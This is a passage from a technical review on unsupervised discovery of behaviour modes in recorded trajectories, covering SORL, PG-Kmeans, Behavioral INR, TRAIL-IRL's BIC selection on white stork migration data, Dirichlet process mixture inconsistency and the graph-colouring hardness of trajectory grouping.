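PG-Kmeans assigns each trajectory to exactly one cluster. In *Stylized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a method with partial membership, SORL, which first separates playing styles and then trains a high-scoring policy for each. Like PG-Kmeans, its first stage alternates between updating policies and updating memberships, but every policy learns from every trajectory, weighted by the estimated probability that the trajectory belongs to that policy.

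If all $m$ policies are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes that probability proportional to the product of the policy's action probabilities over the trajectory. SORL uses their sum instead:

$$\hat{p}(z = i \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \mu_i(a \mid s),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th policy and $Z$ makes the memberships add up to 1. Mao and colleagues made this change because multiplying over long trajectories was numerically unstable and pushed almost every membership to 0 or 1.

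Suppose that over 100 steps one policy gives each recorded action a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5. The product of these probabilities is more than 80 million times larger for the first policy, but using the sum gives that policy a membership of only 0.55. Early in training, when the policies are still poor, this weaker separation may prevent a bad start from becoming permanent. Later on, it discards evidence about which policy produced the trajectory.

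The sum can be higher for a policy that could not have produced the trajectory than for one that could. A policy that gives 99 of 100 actions a probability of 1 and the last a probability of 0 has a sum of 99, although it could never have taken the last action. A policy that gives every action a probability of 0.9 could have produced the trajectory, but its sum is only 90. Adding logarithms, as PG-Kmeans does, avoids the numerical problem and still penalises the impossible action.

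SORL requires the user to choose $m$, the number of policies. Mao and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on a small shooting game, using a dataset they had built from two styles, shooting the opponent and collecting stars. They trained two to five policies, and their measures of performance and consistency hardly changed. With five, some policies were near-duplicates, such as two that earned 2.6 and 2.9 points from shooting and 0.5 each from stars. A user who didn't know that the dataset contained two styles could not have learned it from those measures.

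Human play has no true style labels, so Mao and colleagues measured diversity by how evenly the trajectories spread over the clusters. A random division into equal groups would maximise this measure. Some of the differences they found are still easy to recognise. In a basketball video game, the three learned policies scored 83, 67 and 33 per cent of their goals from inside the restricted area near the basket.

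Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, uses a similar alternation on records of students and patients, but groups the records by the rewards people seem to pursue. Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, object that styles found without supervision, such as SORL's, are often hard to interpret or control. They write short programs that label stretches of a trajectory, for instance as slow or fast. The resulting categories are clear, but they cover only behaviours that somebody thought of beforehand.

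### Results on known mixtures

Hu and colleagues tested their methods on eight datasets with known sources. Four are D4RL's medium-expert sets, with two policies each. Three others use a 9 × 9 grid in which 30 per cent of moves are random:

- In Takeball, four policies each fetch a different ball first.
- In Diagonal, five policies take different routes between opposite corners.
- In Extra, three policies seek, ignore or avoid two marked squares.

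The last dataset, Pathfollowing, has three controllers that steer a ball to a target. One has no preferred route, one goes up first and one goes right first.

The comparison includes K-means on the codes of an ordinary autoencoder, K-means on episode scores, and deep embedded clustering (DEC), which trains an autoencoder and then repeatedly tightens the groups among its codes. The figures are mean NMI:

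| Dataset | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | Autoencoder + K-means | DEC | SORL clustering | Score + K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Walker2D | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Takeball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.54 | – |
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | – |
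| Pathfollowing | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.14 | – |
| Extra | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.00 | – |

The ordinary autoencoder had the same encoder and decoder design as CAAE but scored close to zero almost everywhere, so CAAE's advantage must come largely from shaping the codes into groups during training instead of afterwards.

Two of the locomotion tasks are easier than they look because the expert gets higher scores. Sorting episodes by score alone reached 0.97 on HalfCheetah and 0.86 on Hopper. The Ant and Walker2D results are better evidence that the methods distinguish between policies, since scores helped little there.

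The SORL column provides little evidence about soft assignment because, according to their appendix, Hu and colleagues ran only SORL's clustering stage and replaced its soft assignment with a hard one. They still cite these results to support their argument that partial memberships make SORL's clusters too alike. The PG-Kmeans column also benefits from restarts. A single run on the Hopper averaged 0.258, well below the 0.84 for SORL.

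Single runs were unstable on all four locomotion tasks:

| Dataset | Mean NMI of a single run | Share of runs that succeeded | NMI of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.495 | 50% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Ant | 0.745 | 85% | 0.83–0.94 |
| Walker2D | 0.557 | 50% | 0.70–0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.258 | 25% | 0.99–1.00 |

Judging by the means, the failed runs on the HalfCheetah and the Hopper scored about zero. If a quarter of runs succeed, five independent attempts have a 76 per cent chance of at least one success. Hu and colleagues, who apparently used five restarts, report that 80 per cent of their best-of-N trials on the Hopper succeeded. The 0.99 in the main table therefore seems to describe only the successful trials. Counting the failures as zero would lower it to about 0.8.

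The starting number of clusters mattered less than the random initialization. With ten clusters on the locomotion data, DEC's NMI fell from about 0.8 to 0.5, roughly the score for splitting two equally large policies into ten equal groups without any mixing (0.46). PG-Kmeans's NMI fell less, and with merging it hardly fell at all. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D it rose, because extra clusters made a collapse into one group less likely. But the merging step was given the true number of policies, so this tests how well the method recovers from a wrong starting count, not whether it can find the right one.

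### Why two datasets defeated the methods

In Pathfollowing, the three controllers steer the ball differently only near the start. In Extra, the policy that ignores the marked squares and the one that avoids them can take almost the same route on some maps. When policies rarely conflict, one network can imitate several of them with little loss, so separating them barely improves the objective.

A rough calculation shows that the reward for separating two policies can be smaller than the effect of imperfect training. Suppose two equally common policies take 40 steps per episode and disagree on two of them. A shared policy has to give each of the conflicting actions a probability of 1/2, which lowers the log-likelihood by $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.4$ per episode. If imperfect training lowers it by another 0.05 per step, that further reduction is 2.0 per episode. A grouping that only makes the networks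 easier to train, for example by putting similar maps together, could then achieve a higher $J$ than the true grouping.

Restarts don't help if a wrong grouping scores better on the objective than the right one. On these two datasets, Hu and colleagues found no clear relation between CAAE's loss and its NMI, so they did not use loss to select among CAAE runs. Choosing PG-Kmeans runs by $J$ may be similarly unreliable when conflicts are rare. An analyst without labels would see a good fit and have no sign that the groups were wrong.

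PG-Kmeans also produces a usable policy for each cluster. On the three locomotion tasks with published comparison scores, its best policies beat behaviour cloning on the pooled data:

| Dataset | PG-Kmeans | Cloning all data | Cloning the top 10% by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 83.4 | 55.9 | 90.1 |
| Walker2D | 104.5 | 99.0 | 108.7 |
| Hopper | 87.2 | 52.3 | 111.2 |

Cloning the highest-scoring tenth of the episodes did even better, but it needs a score for every episode, while PG-Kmeans needs only enough reward information to tell which of its few policies is best. Hu and colleagues stopped training early to save time, so longer training might produce better policies from the same clusters.

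### Shortcut learning and Behavioral INR

In Minari's public data, a model can often identify the policy from the states alone. In other data, the actions alone may be enough because one agent pushes harder on average. Kang and Narasimhan treat both as cases of *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a clue that happens to work on the data at hand. They built tests in which such clues become unreliable.

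The main test uses the same policies as training, but its episodes come from different states or have different action statistics. For the simulated robots, it uses steps at which different policies took similar actions. A model that has learned an agent's rule for choosing actions should pass, but one that recognises the agent by its usual states or average action should fail.

Their own method, *Behavioral INR*, borrows from implicit neural representations of images. Such a representation stores a picture as a function that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Behavioral INR stores an agent's behaviour as a function that takes a state and returns an action. All episodes share one network, and each episode has its own code of 64 numbers. The code $z$ adjusts the network by scaling and shifting the values $h$ inside it:

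$$h' = \gamma(z) \odot h + \beta(z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

CAAE also predicts actions from a state and a code, but its encoder computes the code in a single pass. Behavioral INR finds the code by fitting. For a new episode, it freezes the shared network $f$ and adjusts only $z$, in 40 small steps, to solve

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_t \lVert f(s_t; z) - a_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert^2$$

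when the actions are continuous. An encoder can fill its code with anything it notices about the trajectory. A fitted code has to make the function reproduce the recorded responses. Fitting also works for episodes of any length, though it takes more computation for each one.

To see whether the codes identify policies, Kang and Narasimhan trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the finished codes and the true labels. The clearest success was on the Hopper, where all four main models reached a perfect score with the public data. On an enlarged set with more and longer episodes, labelled 20x, Behavioral INR still scored 1.00, while the three alternatives scored 0.76, 0.62 and 0.50. Each figure comes from only two random seeds. When the training and testing conditions were swapped, Behavioral INR led by less, 0.74 to 0.72.

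The other datasets give a less favourable picture:

| Dataset | Behavioral INR | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Formula 1, 21 drivers | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| DROID, robot arms guided by people | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lichess, online chess | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Its best result on real recordings is on Formula 1, where guessing would score 0.05, but the probe still named the wrong driver about four times out of five. In the reverse test the score was 0.053, close to chance. The DROID figures are uncertain, because a second table in the same work gives 0.67 for Behavioral INR and for two of the alternatives on what appears to be the same test. On chess, encoders that read the history of moves did clearly better. Kang and Narasimhan attribute this to repeated openings and positions, which make a player's habits easy to recognise.

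These results suggest that average actions are safer to use on some kinds of data than on others. TAAT contains no states, so it depends entirely on the kind of clue that the Hopper test is designed to weaken, though nobody has run TAAT or seed-and-filter on that test. Average actions are a more reasonable choice for data like DROID, where Kang and Narasimhan think each person's typical movements identify them. An analyst usually can't tell beforehand which kind of data they have.

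PG-Kmeans should in principle be less prone to grouping episodes by region of the state space instead of by policy, because its objective scores only the actions, given the states. In practice, it may still do so, because a network trained on one region may predict actions badly in another. If the random initialization happens to put episodes from the same region together, each cluster's network will predict its own region best, and the episodes may stay in their initial clusters.

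Behavioral INR produces codes but doesn't count modes or assign episodes to groups, so an analyst would still have to cluster the codes with K-means, DBSCAN or a similar method. A high probe score doesn't guarantee that clustering would work, because the probe learns from true labels which differences matter. In the Formula 1 data, the codes also record the circuit, and Kang and Narasimhan note that there are more shortcuts for identifying the circuit than the driver. Clustering those codes without labels could well produce one group per circuit.

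## How can a statistical model choose the number of modes?

Hu and colleagues' objective can't be used to choose the number of clusters, because a finer grouping never scores worse. If a statistical model penalises each extra behaviour, adding one improves the score only when the fit to the data improves by more than the penalty, so the score can be used to choose the number.

A *mixture model* of trajectories assumes that a hidden draw precedes each episode. The draw picks policy $j$ with probability $w_j$, and that policy then acts for the whole episode. The probability of a recorded trajectory is therefore a weighted sum over the $K$ policies, and the log-likelihood of $n$ independent trajectories is

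$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, p(\tau_i \mid \pi_j).$$

Like Hu and colleagues' objective, $\ell$ favours more policies. On real data, an extra policy usually raises $\ell$ slightly by fitting chance patterns in the sample, so an analyst who only maximised the likelihood would keep adding policies.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts this advantage:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\,\hat{\ell} + d \log n,$$

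where $\hat{\ell}$ is the highest log-likelihood found, $d$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of independent observations. Lower is better. The penalty counts parameters, not groups, so a group that takes many numbers to describe costs more than a simple one.

The earlier example has two opposite sorting policies, with three episodes each and four parts per episode. A model with one policy has two parameters, the probabilities of moving a red part and a blue part to the right. Each additional policy adds two more probabilities and a weight.

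| Policies in the model | Log-likelihood | Free parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16.6 | 2 | 36.9 |
| 2 | −4.2 | 5 | 17.3 |
| 3 | −4.2 | 8 | 22.7 |

The third policy does not improve the fit and adds 5.4 points to the penalty, so BIC selects two policies. This works because the policies have few parameters. For the neural networks in PG-Kmeans, the number of weights is a poor measure of how flexibly a network can fit data, and nobody has shown that BIC would select the right number of clusters.

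### Preferences and temperature

*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) keeps each policy small by describing the agent's goals instead of its actions. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers from recorded behaviour a reward function that would explain it.

The link between reward and behaviour runs through the value of each action. Let $f(s,a)$ be the immediate reward, $P$ the known probabilities of moving between states, and $\gamma$ a discount on the future (0.95 in their experiments). Then

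$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

and the agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}.$$

The *temperature* $\lambda$ sets how consistently the agent picks the better action. Suppose a migrating bird values flying south at 0.8 and staying put at 0.2. With these same preferences, it flies south 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.2, but only 65 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.

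Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged, so a method that assumes all agents have the same temperature can mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in preference. If two birds share the reward $f$ but have temperatures of 0.5 and 1, a model that fixes the temperature at 1 can fit both exactly by assigning them rewards $2f$ and $f$. It then reports two groups, even though the birds have the same preferences.

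Zhu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the size of every reward. They prove that the remaining quantities are then unique if the environment is known and the trajectories are long enough. Their model pairs each of $K$ rewards with each of $H$ temperatures, which makes $K \times H$ *cells*. Each trajectory belongs to one cell throughout.

To test whether temperature matters, they compared this crossed model with one that has the same number of components but a single temperature, so that only the rewards can differ. Both models learned from 300 simulated trajectories of 1,000 steps each. The last column below gives the score for a grouping that gets every preference right and ignores temperature completely:

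| Rewards × temperatures in the data | ARI, crossed model | ARI, one temperature | ARI if only preferences are separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.974 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.639 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| 2 × 4 | 0.460 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.922 | 0.571 | 0.571 |

The last two columns agree almost exactly. The single-temperature model seems to have sorted the trajectories correctly by preference and left its spare components nearly empty, so these simulations don't show one preference splitting into false groups. When the size of the reward is fixed, a second reward can't reproduce the effect of a second temperature, so the model groups careful and erratic agents together. Methods that leave the size free risk creating false groups.

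### How TRAIL-IRL fits the model

For given values of $K$ and $H$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pool all the trajectories, count how often each action occurs in each state, and work back to one reward and one temperature that roughly reproduce those counts. Make many starting points by varying the reward's direction and spreading out the temperatures.
2. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that it belongs to each cell.
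3. Set each cell's weight to its average membership probability.
4. Adjust each reward by a small step that improves the fit, with every trajectory weighted by its membership, then rescale the reward to its fixed size. Reject the step if the fit gets worse.
5. Search a grid of values for each temperature in the same way.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until almost nothing changes, and keep the starting point that ends with the highest likelihood.

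Step 2 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose one reward favours flying south and another favours staying, and a bird follows its preference 95 per cent of the time at one temperature (consistent) and 65 per cent at the other (erratic). Each pairing of a reward with a temperature is a cell. If all four cells are equally common, a bird that flies south on seven days out of ten has an 89 per cent probability of preferring south and being erratic, 7 per cent of preferring staying and being erratic, and 4 per cent of preferring south and being consistent. As in SORL, each trajectory is then used to update every cell in proportion to that cell's probability.

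The analyst runs the whole procedure for every candidate pair $(K, H)$ and picks the pair with the lowest BIC. If $p$ numbers describe a reward, the parameter count is

$$d = K(p-1) + H + (KH - 1).$$

Each reward loses one free number because its size is fixed, and the last weight follows from the others.

### BIC on simulated data

Zhu and colleagues tested the choice of $K$ and $H$ on an 8 × 10 grid, where each reward draws the agent towards a different corner. They generated data from five known combinations, 50 times each, and used BIC to choose among all pairs with up to four rewards and four temperatures.

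| Data generated from | Both numbers correct |
|---|---|
| 1 reward, 1 temperature | 100% |
| 3 rewards, 1 temperature | 98% |
| 2 rewards, 2 temperatures | 100% |
| 2 rewards, 3 temperatures | 98% |
| 3 rewards, 2 temperatures | 90% |

Seven of the 250 runs were wrong, each with one reward or temperature too many. The first row shows that BIC, unlike a silhouette search, can return a single group.

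These conditions were favourable because the simulated agents obeyed the fitted model exactly, the environment was known, and each of the 300 trajectories had 1,000 steps. Shorter trajectories make it much harder to tell which cell an agent belongs to. With two rewards and two temperatures, the ARI fell from 0.97 at 1,000 steps to 0.56 at 100. Cutting the number of trajectories from 300 to 50 at 1,000 steps made almost no difference. The order-selection test did not include short trajectories.

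### The white storks

The real trajectories are shorter, with about 74 daily moves each. Zhu and colleagues used GPS records of 79 white storks tagged in south-west Germany, taking one location a day from August to October. They treated each bird's autumn as one trajectory, which gave 140 in total. The map has 7,893 cells, each 20 km wide, and a bird can stay in its cell or move in one of eight directions. Each reward has five parameters, four for where the bird prefers to be and one for how much it prefers to stay put.

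This table gives each model's BIC minus the lowest one:

| | 1 temperature | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reward class | 710.68 | 281.33 | 220.21 | 178.21 |
| 2 | 290.81 | 82.42 | 43.69 | 42.78 |
| 3 | 179.08 | 32.33 | 1.75 | 21.89 |
| 4 | 198.16 | 24.68 | 0.00 | 13.78 |
| 5 | 203.96 | 47.40 | 24.82 | 5.73 |

The winning model has four reward classes and three temperatures. Its 30 free parameters are 4 × 4 = 16 reward values, 3 temperatures and 11 weights. Since $\log 140 = 4.94$, the penalty is 30 × 4.94, or about 148.

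The evidence for several temperatures is overwhelming, since the best model with only one is 179 BIC points behind. The evidence for a fourth reward class is very weak. Going from three classes to four adds seven parameters, so the log-likelihood has to rise by 17.3 to offset the BIC penalty, and it rose by about 18.2. On the usual reading of BIC, the four-class model's lead of 1.75 corresponds to odds of about 2.4 to 1 in its favour.

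The result also depends on what counts as an independent observation. Zhu and colleagues use the 140 trajectories. But many birds contribute several autumns, and a bird may well keep its habits, which is a reason to count birds. Rewards, on the other hand, are estimated from daily moves, of which there are 10,343. Recalculating the table with each value of $n$ gives three different winners:

| Unit counted | $n$ | Reward classes | Temperatures | Lead over the next-best model |
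|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 79 | 5 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Autumns | 140 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Daily moves | 10,343 | 3 | 3 | 11.8 |

The best model in the first row is the largest the team tried, so a larger one might have done better. "Between three and five" is a fairer summary of the number of preferences than "four".

The four classes are easy to recognise. Birds in the first fly directly south-west, averaging 46 km a day. Those in the second head the same way but make longer stops and average 29 km a day. Those in the third mostly stay in the north, and those in the fourth travel deep into Africa. The fourth class is the most likely one for only 6 of the 140 trajectories, all at the highest temperature.

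Age provides some independent support for the northern class, because the model did not use age data. Each extra year of age was associated with a rise of 10.8 percentage points in the probability of belonging to that class, after adjusting for sex and calendar year. This makes it more likely that staying north is a real difference between birds rather than a product of the fitting. It provides little evidence about whether the two south-western classes are really separate.

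### When a component is not a mode

BIC compares only the candidate models, and all of them may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues assume that a bird's preferences stay fixed all autumn. A stork that feeds in Germany for a month and then leaves for Africa breaks this assumption, and the model with the best BIC may be one that adds an extra class to fit such birds. Other models let behaviour switch within an episode.

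More data makes this worse. Suppose an extra class with seven parameters improves the log-likelihood by just 0.1 per trajectory, only because the model's form is slightly wrong. With 100 trajectories, the gain is 10 and the BIC penalty is 16.1, so selecting by BIC excludes the class. With 1,000 trajectories, the gain is 100 and the penalty is only 24.2, so selecting by BIC includes it. The number of classes then grows with the dataset, even though the agents are the same.

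Whether the number of components in a mixture model matches the number of modes depends on what each component describes. Engineers often fit recorded robot arm movements with a Gaussian mixture model, whose components are bell-shaped clouds. Von Hartz, Röfer and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Discrete-Time Gaussian Process Mixtures for Robot Policy Learning*, point out that each cloud usually covers a short, nearly straight stretch of the movement. The number of clouds needed therefore depends on how curved the path is. An arm that always opens a door in the same way has one mode but may need several clouds.

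In von Hartz and colleagues' model, each component is a complete way of doing the task. It consists of a sequence of bell curves, one for each moment, at 20 moments a second. Each curve gives the average position at that moment and how much the demonstrations vary around it. A mixture of such sequences can represent two ways of hanging up a mug. An earlier mixture of movement models needed the number of modes in advance, whereas von Hartz and colleagues estimate the modes from the demonstrations. On tasks with several solutions, their robot's success rate was 48 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. This is good evidence that the policy works but only indirect evidence that the number of modes is correct, since a robot can succeed even when the model has one mode too many.

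The method can learn from five demonstrations, but counting modes from so few is difficult. A ten-second movement has 200 moments, and describing a position in three dimensions takes nine parameters at each (three for the average and six for the spread), so a second mode would add about 1,800 parameters. Under BIC with $n = 5$, that would raise the penalty by about 2,900 points. But a mode fitted to three demonstrations or fewer has no spread in at least one direction, so its likelihood is infinite and outweighs any penalty. An analyst has to impose a minimum spread before the comparison means anything, and the number of modes chosen then depends partly on that minimum.

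### Letting the number of groups grow

BIC requires a separate fit for every candidate number of modes. A *Dirichlet process mixture* instead treats the grouping as unknown and allows any number of groups. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) applied this idea to trajectories, with one reward function per group.

Their algorithm takes one trajectory at a time out of its group and reassigns it. If group $k$ has $n_k$ other members and reward $r_k$, then

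$$P(\text{join group } k) \propto n_k\, p(\tau \mid r_k), \qquad P(\text{open a new group}) \propto \alpha\, \overline{p}(\tau),$$

where $\overline{p}(\tau)$ is the trajectory's average probability over all the rewards that the analyst considers possible beforehand. Large groups attract new members, but a trajectory that fits none of them well tends to open its own.

Suppose the existing groups have seven and three members and $\alpha = 1$. The trajectory's probability is 0.001 under the first group's reward, 0.002 under the second's, and 0.02 on average under a new one. Multiplying these by the group sizes, and by $\alpha$ for the new group, gives 0.007, 0.006 and 0.02, so the algorithm puts the trajectory in a new group with a probability of 61 per cent. It repeats such moves many times, adjusting the rewards as it goes, to produce a large sample of groupings. The share of these groupings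 that have three groups, for example, estimates the probability that there are three.

The *concentration parameter* $\alpha$ controls how readily groups form. For 140 trajectories, the prior expected number of groups is 1.5 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, 5.5 if it is 1, and 27.6 if it is 10. The data can override this prior, but with short or few trajectories, choosing $\alpha$ partly amounts to choosing $K$.

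Choi and Kim tested the method on a driving game with three driving styles and three short trajectories of each. Over ten datasets it found 3.1 or 3.3 groups on average, depending on the prior for the rewards. They then recorded four people playing *Mario Bros* in different styles, three times each, and the method returned five groups:

| Player | Groups of the three trajectories |
|---|---|
| Expert | 1, 1, 1 |
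| Coin collector | 1, 2, 2 |
| Enemy killer | 3, 3, 4 |
| Player who avoids both | 5, 5, 5 |

Choi and Kim count one error, the coin collector's trajectory in the expert's group, but the enemy killer's third trajectory is also alone in group 4. The ARI is 0.63, compared with 0.33 for an older method that needs a maximum number of groups. The model fixes the same consistency for all players and lets the size of the rewards vary, so it can produce the false groups described earlier. Here the rewards of the two enemy-killer groups also differ in direction. Both groups have the same reward for killing an enemy, but their rewards for collecting a coin are −1.00 and −0.42.

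In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) recovered two reward types on a 10 × 10 grid with an ARI of 1.000. Their comparison method scored 0.000, but it assumes a single expert and so can only return one group.

### Does the count settle on the truth?

Ideally, the probability of the correct number approaches 1 as the data grow, a property called *consistency*. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, proved that a Dirichlet process mixture can lack this property even when the data come from one bell curve and the model's components have exactly the right shape. In their example, the probability that there is one group goes to 0 as the data grow.

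The cause is that the prior favours tiny extra groups, however large the dataset is. With $\alpha = 1$ and $n$ observations, the prior probability that all of them form one group is $1/n$. The probability that one particular observation is alone and the rest form one group is $1/(n(n-1))$. Any of the $n$ observations could be the lone one, so the total probability of these splits is $1/(n-1)$. This is almost equal to $1/n$, whether $n$ is ten or ten million. A lone observation usually fits well enough in a group of its own, so the data don't rule out the split either.

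Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) proves the general theorem that, for many kinds of data and a fixed $\alpha$, the probability of the true number of components does not approach 1, though it need not go to 0. In their simulations with four true components, the typical grouping had four large groups and a few tiny ones. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises the theorem.

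Choi and Kim's model appears to meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers discrete data if at least one outcome is possible under every component. This condition holds on a finite grid with episodes of fixed length, because every action has some probability under every reward. Group 4 in the Mario data has only one trajectory and looks like the kind of extra group the theorem leads us to expect, but twelve trajectories are too few to tell.

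Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of the model, which remains excellent for estimating the overall distribution of the data. Many analysts ignore the smallest groups, which risks losing a rare behaviour, as does the stopping limit in seed-and-filter.

*Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) offers a better remedy: estimating $\alpha$ from the data, as most practitioners already do, instead of fixing it. The prior odds of splitting off one observation into its own group are about $\alpha$ to 1, so if the estimate of $\alpha$ can fall towards zero, extra groups become less likely. The paper proves that the estimated number of groups then converges to the true number in cases where it fails to do so with a fixed $\alpha$.

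Their general proof requires components that do not overlap at all, such as blocks of values separated by gaps. Trajectory models like Choi and Kim's never meet this requirement, because every trajectory is possible under every reward. Estimating $\alpha$ is still sensible for these models, but nobody has proved that it gives the correct number of modes.

The other remedy is to drop the Dirichlet process and put a prior directly on the number of components. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) cites a 1994 proof that this is consistent for continuous data, provided that only one set of components could have produced the distribution. Miller and Harrison also recommend it, but expect the estimates to be much worse when the components have the wrong form. A prior on the number of preferences would not help when an animal's preferences change over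 time, such as a stork whose preferences change in September.

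## Is there always one correct set of modes?

Looking for the number of modes makes sense only if the recordings have a correct one, and sometimes they don't. Different sets of policies can produce exactly the same data, and behaviour can vary so smoothly that any boundary between modes is arbitrary.

### Two pairs of policies, one dataset

Hu and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. For the sorting robot, suppose each episode contains a single part, red or blue, which the robot moves right or left, so only four trajectories are possible. Policies A (red right, blue left) and B (red left, blue right) can together produce all four. Policies C (everything right) and D (everything left) can also produce all four together.

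| Trajectory | If the policies are A and B | If the policies are C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Red part, moved right | A | C |
| Red part, moved left | B | D |
| Blue part, moved right | B | C |
| Blue part, moved left | A | D |

If both colours are equally common and both policies in a pair act equally often, each trajectory has a probability of 1/4 under either pair. No method can therefore tell which pair produced the data, however many episodes it has. The two groupings are also unrelated, with an NMI of 0, so a method that returned C and D when the true labels were A and B would get the lowest possible score, even though its policies account for every recorded action.

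Unequal shares of the episodes can distinguish the two groupings. Suppose C produced 70 per cent of the episodes and D the rest, and both saw the same mix of colours. The robot then moves 70 per cent of the red parts and 70 per cent of the blue parts right. A and B can't reproduce this, because if A produced 70 per cent of the episodes, only 30 per cent of the blue parts would go right. Over 100 such episodes, a mixture model that estimates the shares would favour C and D by odds of about 3,700 to 1. The objective in Policy-Guided K-means doesn't depend on the shares, so both groupings still reach its maximum. If the analyst doesn't know how many policies there are, even a model that estimates the shares can't identify the policies, because a mixture of all four, with 50 per cent from C, 20 per cent each from A and B, and 10 per cent from D, also sends 70 per cent of each colour right.

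Longer episodes are a better remedy. A single episode in which the robot moves a red part right and then a blue part right could not have come from A or B. With four parts per episode, seven in eight episodes contain both colours.

Hu and colleagues are less concerned about single trajectories that fit either of two groups, because the policies themselves then stay the same.

### Grouping trajectories as graph colouring

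A *graph* is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. The K-colouring problem is to give each node one of $K$ colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Hu and colleagues turn a dataset into a graph by making each trajectory a node and joining any two that take different actions in the same state. Each colour is then a cluster, and any valid colouring is a grouping that $K$ deterministic policies could have produced.

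The four sorting trajectories form a graph with two separate edges, one for red parts and one for blue. Each edge allows two colourings, which makes four in total, but swapping the graph's two colours throughout gives the same grouping, so there are only two groupings, the ones in the table. If the parts came in ten colours instead of two, the graph would have ten separate edges and there would be $2^9 = 512$ equally valid groupings.

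The smallest number of colours that works also gives only a lower limit on the number of policies. If A, B, C and D had all produced episodes, two colours would still be enough.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that could solve every case efficiently would also solve a large family of famously hard problems efficiently. Their proof turns any graph into a dataset. Each node becomes a trajectory, and for each edge, they pick a state and give the two connected trajectories different actions in it. A method that could always group trajectories quickly could then colour any graph quickly.

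The printed construction mistakenly lets unrelated edges share a state, which creates contradictions that the graph doesn't have. For example, two colours are enough for the four-node chain 1–4–3–2. The procedure uses the same state for the edges 1–4 and 2–3, giving the first node of each pair one action and the second node the other. Trajectory 1 then contradicts trajectory 3 as well as trajectory 4. Since 3 and 4 also contradict each other, the dataset needs three policies. Giving every edge its own state repairs the proof.

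A second mistake is the claim by Hu and colleagues that three-colouring is NP-complete when the maximum degree is at least two. The *degree* of a node is here the number of other trajectories that a trajectory contradicts. Three-colouring is easy when the maximum degree is two or three. If no node has more than two neighbours, the graph consists of chains and loops, which can always be coloured with three colours. The case of degree three follows from Brooks' theorem. *Brooks' Vertex-Colouring Theorem in Linear Time* (2014) states that a graph with maximum degree $\Delta$ can be coloured with $\Delta$ colours unless it is a complete graph (every node is joined to every other) or a loop with an odd number of nodes. With degree three, three colours therefore fail only if four trajectories all contradict one another, which is simple to check. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the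 colouring in time proportional to the size of the graph.

The problem becomes hard at degree four. This is a classical result, and *Small H-coloring problems for bounded degree digraphs* (2012) proves it again. *Most Classic Problems Remain NP-hard on Relative Neighborhood Graphs and their Relatives* (2021) describes a proof that works even for graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges. Hu and colleagues' overall conclusion still holds, because a trajectory in a real dataset may contradict thousands of others.

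The hardness result is about the worst cases, and many datasets are much easier. If every two trajectories from different policies conflict somewhere, the grouping is unique and easy to find, because two trajectories belong together exactly when they don't conflict. With only two policies, the problem is always easy and can be solved by colouring one node, giving its neighbours the other colour, and continuing. The result also assumes deterministic policies. A random policy may take different actions in the same state, so a conflict no longer proves that two trajectories came from different policies.

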